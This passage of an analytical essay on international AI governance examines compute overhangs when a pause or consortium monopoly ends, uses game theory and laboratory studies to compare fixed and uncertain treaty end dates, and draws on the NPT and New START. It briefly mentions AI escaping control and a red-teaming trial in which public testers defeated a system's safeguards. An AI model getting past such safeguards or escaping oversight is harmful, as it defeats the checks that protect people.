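The one-month figure is hard to take literally. The model doesn't account for experiments that can't start until others finish, however many chips are available. On the other hand, it also leaves out any methods that researchers discover during the wait. If chip output were frozen at a fixed amount of computing power a year, the same equations would give about 11 months after a five-year wait, or about nine if chip production returned to its old growth rate on the day of the restart.

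### Whether faster means more dangerous

Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet.

In Gan's equations, the step hazard of a given advance is the same at any speed. If a developer moves twice as fast, the monthly hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so five months at 2 percent a month add up to the same total as ten months at 1 percent. A faster developer also spends less time with each dangerous model, so its state hazard falls.

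If the developer pauses for twelve months at the beginning, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety in that time. Waiting adds little danger because the early model is fairly harmless, and the developer then passes through the more dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model in use by then is more dangerous.

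Running risky experiments sooner can change when a catastrophe might happen without changing how likely it is. According to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of whether faster progress endangers civilisation, this holds only if the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are going on at the same time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth adds danger if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in a passage of the newer version quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). This exception matters most when a monopoly is due to end. Gan names the same condition and equates it with the worry about overhang.

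Even a small departure from proportionality between hazard and speed matters. If the monthly hazard of advancing is proportional to speed raised to the power *p*, a developer that moves *s* times as fast faces *s*^(*p* − 1) times the total hazard for the same step. For a developer that makes 18 months of progress in one month at a steady pace, the total hazard is unchanged if *p* = 1, about a third higher if *p* = 1.1, and 18 times as high if *p* = 2.

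Nobody has measured *p*. It is probably above 1 for a jump of this size, because evaluators need time to test a model and governments need time to react to the results. At eighteen times the usual speed, a developer could train several stronger models before anyone understood a warning sign in the first.

The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves. This was one reason Plan A provides for destroying chips if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when moving too fast is riskier and capable AI can help with safety work. According to Gan, Bostrom (2026) likewise lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

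Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more favourable to speed in general, finding in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high, since standing still prolongs any existing danger. 2PM, a business newsletter, treats this as a case against slowing down almost anything. But the paper's argument concerns the long-run growth of technology as a whole, and the 2024 version notes that policy can often speed up or delay particular technologies separately. The argument doesn't show that five years of AI progress would be safe if it happened in one month.

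### The search for earlier examples

If overhangs were common, they should appear in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs, taken from a database with 135 entries and 21 of the group's own case studies. The group looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth back to the trend, and in short found no examples.

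The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and barely resumed until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend before stalling again. Few people had put much money into the record. In a more important field, someone might have adopted the new technology sooner and avoided the jump.

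Two other cases are not clear examples of a jump after limits were lifted. Progress in optical cables paused and then recovered rapidly, but the pause came from a technical difficulty, because the next generation needed three changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry improved and other countries kept producing it. AI Impacts found no good price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

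A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested the navies of the 1930s and 1940s as an example of overhang. Aircraft kept improving while the treaties limited ships, and by the commenter's count American carrier strength then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The study's author checked and found a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The tonnage data were also unreliable, in places off by a factor of about ten. Another commenter objected that the United States built carriers because it was at war, and would not have built so many otherwise. That objection seems right, because the big expansion came years after the treaties lapsed.

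The Soviet Union's 45 nuclear tests in 65 days after the moratorium may be a better example. They show how quickly a state can work through a backlog of ideas when it has prepared the sites in advance, though they don't meet the study's standard because the number of tests doesn't measure progress.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare, and they apply unevenly to a consortium:

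- Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974 American scientists stopped certain genetic experiments, and a year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. A consortium's staff and supporters would presumably also want it to continue. But a treaty with a fixed end date expires unless its members agree to renew it, and a single important member can refuse.
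- A ban drives away investors and students, who may not come back. This fits a halt much better than a consortium, which would keep training people at the frontier and showing the world what was possible.
- A ban reduces demand for the technology's main input, so the input stops improving as fast. Whether this would happen with AI chips is disputed. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant replied that demand for running existing models would keep rising during a training pause, and that chips had a market in video games before AI companies wanted them.

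The search is therefore decent evidence that bans seldom end completely, but weaker evidence about what happens when they do. Almost no important technology has been halted by international agreement and then restarted on a known date. According to the study, AI development would more likely resume at its old pace or more slowly, though an overhang is still plausible.

A full catch-up is also doubtful for practical reasons. AI Impacts notes that developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, data and talent that speed up later progress, and a country that has stopped loses some of these. A consortium, though, would have done the large runs itself, so members that inherited its records and staff could skip much of the learning. The other members would have the chips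 but would still need to gain the experience.

### Being ready on the first day

The larger the jump governments expect, the more each gains from being ready for it. Suppose a state needs a month after the sunset to rearrange its data centres and assemble a team. If the race to AI that beats experts takes 11 months, as it would in Gan's model after a one-year wait, that state misses about a tenth of the race. If the race takes one month, the best-prepared state could finish before the late one had started.

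Preparation also enlarges the jump in capability. When a government lawfully buys chips to use from the day the limits end, it adds to the overhang and gives its neighbours more reason to buy chips too.

A large expected jump would also make a late breakout more tempting, because a three-week head start might decide a one-month race but hardly matters in an 18-month one.

### Restarting slowly

One reply is that governments able to stop AI development for five years could also restart it gradually. An overhang is dangerous only if someone uses it quickly. AI Impacts therefore recommends raising the ceiling on training over time instead of removing it.

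Gan's model suggests that a controlled restart could make the overhang an advantage. In one version, a developer spends a year only on safety research, then uses an eighth of its compute to repeat the old development path and the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers would get no service from that compute for two and a half years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, and Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rule on how to use its compute.

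Compliance would be harder to verify after a long wait. To repeat the original pace after five years of unrestrained chip growth, a developer would have to limit capability research to about 0.05 percent of its compute. If it secretly used 1 percent, research would start at about four and a half times that pace. Inspectors would have to find that 1 percent among chips used for lawful work and distinguish capability research from safety research, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. A complete halt to large training runs is simpler to verify.

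It may also be unclear who could enforce a slow restart. It would require new limits, and members willing to enforce them after the exclusive right has ended. By then, members may have spent years buying chips so that they could expand quickly. The threat of expulsion would mean little, and the best-prepared members would have the least interest in going slowly. An agreement could extend some powers past the end of the monopoly, as the Iran deal formally did with inspections, but members would still have to want to use them.

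A cap on chip production relies less on members' cooperation at the end. If they accept it early and keep to it, the chips it prevented will not exist when the limits are lifted, whatever anyone then thinks of the agreement. In Gan's model, capping output at a fixed amount of computing power a year would lengthen the race after a five-year wait from one month to about nine, even if production immediately returned to its old growth rate. But the cap would make a consortium less attractive to join, because MacAskill's draft offers the right to buy frontier chips as an incentive.

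## End dates that are uncertain or depend on conditions

A cap on chips would make the end of a monopoly less abrupt, but members would still know when it was coming. Another remedy is to set no end date. The proof that cooperation unravels from the last round requires everybody to know which round is last, and they can't know that if the monopoly could end at any time. This works well in theory, but only while members can't see the end approaching. Most of the conditions proposed for ending an AI agreement would give them years of warning.

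### Why an unknown end can support cooperation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose the chance of another round is always δ. Both states plan to cooperate until one defects, and then to defect permanently.

A state that defects gains 2 now, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. It therefore gains overall only if it expects fewer than one further round. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals 1 when δ is one half. So when δ is at least one half, neither state gains by defecting first. This holds in every round, because the expected number of further rounds stays the same.

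*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives a general formula for the smallest chance of another round that can sustain cooperation. It is *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the immediate gain from defecting divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both amounts are 2 here, so *g* is 1 and the formula also gives one half.

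That minimum assumes each state is sure of the other's plan. If a state thinks its partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate conditionally, cooperation requires at least a 60 percent chance of another round. In general, a state that expects *L* further rounds must believe there is at least a 1/(2*L* − 1) chance that its partner is a conditional cooperator. When there is a 90 percent chance of another round, *L* is 9 and the required chance is about 6 percent.

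A state needs about 5 percent trust to start cooperating in a game of exactly ten rounds, which also has nine rounds after the first. An unknown end therefore gives no advantage at the beginning. It helps later, because the required trust stays at 6 percent for as long as the game lasts, while in the ten-round game it climbs as the last round approaches.

### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

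*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested this with 390 students in Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds, which matched the average length of the random games. The table compares games with a 75 percent chance of another round with games of exactly four rounds. The students had already played three practice games of each kind.

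| Round | Cooperation with a random end | Cooperation with a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In single-round games, only 9 percent of players cooperated, about the same as in the last round of four-round games. Dal Bó also used two similar sets of payoffs. By the formula above, mutual cooperation needed at least a 54 percent chance of another round with the first set and 45 percent with the second. When the chance was 50 percent, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second, which fits the theory.

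Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found that the rule for ending the game had much less effect. They had 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play at least 22 rounds with one partner. Over the first 22 rounds, students cooperated 42 percent of the time when they knew the game would stop after round 22, and 51 percent when they didn't know when it would stop. When a random draw decided after round 22 whether to continue, cooperation over the first 22 rounds was 60 percent with a one-in-six chance of another round and 61 percent with a five-in-six chance.

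None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the two random versions should have differed most, because in theory only the higher chance of another round was enough to support cooperation. But each version had only ten pairs of students, and some pairs cooperated almost always while others hardly ever did, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. The known end did cause a significant drop in cooperation in the last three rounds.

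Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute the disagreement to experience, since Normann and Wallace's students played only one game and had no chance to learn. A later version of that study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), also suggests that people may need practice before the difference matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated how raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent would affect cooperation in the opening round. Cooperation would rise only from 49 to 62 percent in a participant's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth.

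A government facing the end of an AI monopoly would be like a laboratory subject playing for the first time. The experimental evidence for uncertain endings is weakest in these first games, which are the most like a treaty. Governments can hire people to work out the theory, but they would also have to believe that rival governments had done the same.

A known end date may even sustain more cooperation than an uncertain one if players can respond to each other almost at once. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) let 240 participants, mostly students, change their choices six or seven times a second. In games that lasted 20 seconds, participants cooperated 63 percent of the time with a fixed end and 52 percent with a random end of the same average length. In games of about a minute, the two endings gave nearly equal results. With practice,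 players in the fixed games defected later instead of earlier.

Bigoni and colleagues explain that defecting gains very little when the other player can respond within a fraction of a second. They also found that players learned more slowly when the game's length was random, because they couldn't easily tell which strategy earned more. For a consortium, this suggests that inspectors who could expose a breakout within days might do more good than a hidden end date. But the comparison assumes that members can undo the damage as quickly as they discover it, which may not be true if someone has already copied a model.

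### When members can see the end coming

The usual proposal is to end the monopoly when some condition is met. Members don't know the date at first, but they can watch progress toward the condition. A treaty could instead use a monthly lottery to decide when the monopoly ends, but the timing would then not depend on whether AI was safe.

Suppose the members meet monthly and can detect and answer a violation within a month. The first month has a 2 percent chance of being the agreement's last. Everyone knows that this chance will double each month as the condition approaches, and that the seventh month will be the last if the agreement gets that far. The table uses the same payoffs as before. The last column shows the probability a selfish state must assign to its partner being a conditional cooperator.

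| Month | Chance that it is the last | Expected further months | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.2 | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.4 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% | 1.6 | 34% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.9 | 58% |
| 6 | 64% | 0.4 | No amount is enough |
| 7 | 100% | 0 | No amount is enough |

If the monthly chance of an end stayed at 2 percent forever, the state would need only 1 percent trust in any month. In the table, the chance also starts at 2 percent, but the state needs 12 percent trust in the first month because it can foresee that the chance will rise. Once the chance passes one half, a selfish state defects even against a partner it trusts completely.

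If neither state doubts the other's motives, uncertainty about the exact end month doesn't preserve cooperation when both know the latest possible month. If that is month seven, both states will defect then if they reach it, so they have nothing to protect in month six and will defect then too. The same reasoning applies back to month one, so they never cooperate.

An uncertain end date therefore works only if it stays uncertain until the monopoly ends. A condition that could be met suddenly, such as an unexpected scientific breakthrough, would preserve more uncertainty than one that takes years of testing. But governments would have little time to prepare for a sudden end, which would be more dangerous if there were a larger backlog of unused chips.

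It may be easier to keep the date and change what members gain by cheating. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies deposits as a way to restore cooperation when the number of rounds is known. Suppose each state in the example leaves a deposit worth more than 2 points and forfeits it if it defects. A state that defects in the last round then loses more than it gains, so the unravelling never starts. The paper calculates that a horizon of two or three rounds is enough in most of the prisoner's dilemmas it examines, so the players need to commit themselves only briefly.

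Consortium members could deposit money, or place chips in another member's territory, and get them back some time after the sunset. Someone trustworthy would have to hold the deposits, and no deposit would be large enough to deter a leader who expected a short head start to decide everything.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The NPT came into force in 1970, with a decision on its duration due after 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to be permanent, but West Germany and Italy, among others, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever. They compromised on a conference in 1995, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Simply letting it lapse was not one of the options in the treaty.

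Members did not rush to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the 1995 decision on extending it approached. China, France and South Africa joined in the early 1990s, and Ukraine, Algeria and Argentina joined in the last months before the conference. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it before the notice period ended. It was in a dispute with inspectors at the time, so the 1995 date doesn't explain its conduct.

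The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty, and Canada collected supporting signatures from more than half the members. Many non-nuclear members were reluctant to give up a regular chance to demand disarmament, and some preferred a series of 25-year terms. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own bombs, helped arrange a compromise. The members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and goals that included a complete test ban by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and further disarmament. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which Arab states wanted because Israel had stayed outside the treaty.

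When the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, states that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb lost a possible way to leave without giving a reason. Under a fixed term, such a state could have waited for the treaty to end and perhaps left without accusing anyone or breaking a promise. Since 1995, it has had to give three months' notice and name the extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. This made leaving more conspicuous, but the state kept its factories, its experts and its right to withdraw, so a bomb was not much harder to build.

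The non-nuclear states also lost bargaining power, because they had made their concession permanent while the nuclear powers' promises depended on later negotiations. Countries signed the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no nuclear-free zone in the Middle East. Small members of a consortium would have good reason to demand their share of models and chips before agreeing to make the consortium permanent, because afterward they could no longer threaten to let it expire.

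### New START's last day

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It ran for ten years from February 2011 and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments agreed on the full five years just before the treaty would have lapsed in 2021. The treaty allowed no further extension, so everyone knew from then on that it would end on 5 February 2026.

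The treaty limited deployed warheads but not those in storage. The United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, although some could carry three, and it kept 50 empty silos in working order. By independent estimates, each side had more than a thousand long-range warheads in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that both could roughly double their deployed forces by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The treaty thus allowed both sides to keep the capacity to expand their forces, as MacAskill's consortium would allow with chips.

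The arrangement weakened well before its end date. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. Russia also accused the United States of failing to comply, as Finke notes. The approaching expiry probably mattered less than the war.

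In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the New START treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty lapsed. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. About a week after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

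That position resembles the nuclear test moratorium of 1960, when the American pledge had lapsed and each side waited for the other to go first. It is weak evidence that states will show restraint after an agreement expires, because early restraint may only mean that they need time to prepare. Crews can load bombers within days, but putting extra warheads on all the missiles would take months or years. Without inspections, the other side might not be able to count the added warheads.

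### Exit clauses for an AI agreement

Finke surveyed eight treaties and their successors, including the NPT, the Washington naval treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None included specific criteria that would end the treaty once met. A few set a duration, but their terms mainly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. An AI agreement written to end once AI became safe would therefore be new, though the escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty is a precedent for loosening limits when a specified event occurs.

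Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which only raises a limit on training, perhaps in several steps. The table gives Finke's judgements of the main options. "Accuracy" is how well the test reflects whether the danger has passed, and "sovereignty" is how much freedom the option leaves each state.

| Reason to loosen or end the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
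|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The most accurate test for ending the agreement is harder to verify than a date. A fixed date is clear, but Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal would prepare for the restart, and that restricting those preparations would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies and other interested groups would also know exactly when to press governments over renewal.

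Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The members would then need to agree on those conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke took the idea of settling details later from the 1985 ozone convention, which, unlike Finke's proposed agreement, imposed no binding limits in the meantime.

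This gives the members time to learn before they commit. But like New START, it permits only one extension, so the members know the last date on which it can end. They would also negotiate as a deadline approached, and a member that wanted to resume development would only have to withhold its agreement. Under the NPT's clause, by contrast, members could choose how long to continue, and a majority could bind the rest.

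### How the main AI proposals would end

Scher and colleagues set no end date for their proposed halt. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project that proceeds carefully. Leaders might add requirements on unemployment or concentrated power. These conditions appear in the paper's discussion, not in the draft treaty. The treaty's executive council would have to agree unanimously to any change in the treaty, so either the United States or China could block one.

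In a draft for Forethought, MacAskill calls for definitive arrangements no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If the project built AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it hadn't built AGI by 2040, the deadline would be 2045 even if AGI came later. The members would therefore know the deadline at least five years ahead, as long as they agreed promptly that AGI had arrived. Uncertainty about the date would help most in those last five years, but it would exist only earlier, when cooperation is easiest.

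The draft doesn't say whether the interim terms would continue if the members missed the deadline. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force during its three-year delay, so there was no gap. Without a similar rule, the consortium's members could disagree about whether the monopoly still existed.

| | Scher and colleagues | MacAskill | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens at the end | Leaders lift the halt | Definitive arrangements replace the interim ones | Limits rise, or the agreement ends |
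| Latest date | None | 2045 | Seven years after the start, if members never agree on conditions |
| Who decides whether it is time | The executive council, unanimously | An expert committee decides, if necessary, when AGI has arrived | The members, on conditions a new organisation proposes |
| If members disagree | The halt continues | Unclear | The agreement ends |

Continuing the limits by default protects against a hasty restart, while ending them by default protects members from a permanent monopoly. This choice probably matters more than the number of years, because it determines which side can win by refusing to negotiate.

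### Disputes and manipulation

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human experts. Members could disagree for years about which tasks count and how to measure the cost. They would also have opposite interests in the answer, because a later declaration would delay the talks at which the United States might lose its 52 percent of the votes. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't include appointing the expert committee, so on a plain reading the United States could use its simple majority to choose the experts.

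Safety conditions have the same problem. Finke notes that governments and an expert council could weigh risks differently, with one side more worried about unemployment and the other about AI escaping control. The council could judge narrower technical questions instead, but a system that passes one test can fail the next. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first trial had been the condition for lifting limits, governments might have lifted them before the public challenge revealed the weakness.

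Companies that expect to profit from a restart would direct their research at passing the test, whether or not this made AI safer. Others might try to stop anyone from passing it. Finke warns that if the limits could rise only after a period without serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause one. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. A rule that required no incidents would probably never be met, and a rule that allowed a certain number would give people who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause more.

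If a treaty required a particular country to join a global project before the limits could rise, that country could keep them in place by staying out. Negotiators could reduce problems like this by requiring several kinds of evidence, but each extra requirement would give someone another way to delay the end.

### A monopoly that might never end

Critics of the Iran deal objected to its end dates even assuming Iran complied in full. An agreement without end dates avoids that objection but raises the fear that it will last too long. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a halt should last until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues defend an open-ended halt by arguing that leaders could shorten it later, whereas a pause of about five years might be too short.

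That reasoning is more convincing for a halt than for a consortium. Under a halt, the strongest members give up frontier AI too. In a consortium, they would control the best models until the condition was met, and smaller members would suspect them of finding reasons to delay. A state that expected to remain a junior partner forever might start a secret program in the first year, whereas a known end date would have given it a reason to wait.

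Uncertainty also gives a slow secret program more time. If a program needs six months and the limits end in three, it cannot finish before everyone else may lawfully start. If the limits instead have a constant 2 percent chance of ending each month, they have an 89 percent chance of lasting the six months, however long the monopoly has already run. An uncertain end therefore discourages cheating that brings quick gains, but it removes the protection a fixed date gives against slow programs in the last months.

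An uncertain end date may not reduce lawful preparation either. If the monopoly has a 2 percent chance of ending each month, it has about a one-in-five chance of ending within a year. A cautious government would therefore keep data centres and engineers ready all the time instead of building them up for a particular day. It could afford to, because the chips would earn money in the meantime.

Raising the limits in small steps, as Finke envisages, would avoid some of these difficulties. A state that cheated just before a small increase would gain only a brief lead over what everyone could soon do lawfully, and misjudging safety would do less damage. Inspectors would keep working between steps, and members that cheated would still risk losing later increases. The last step would still remove the remaining limits, but by then they might restrict very little.
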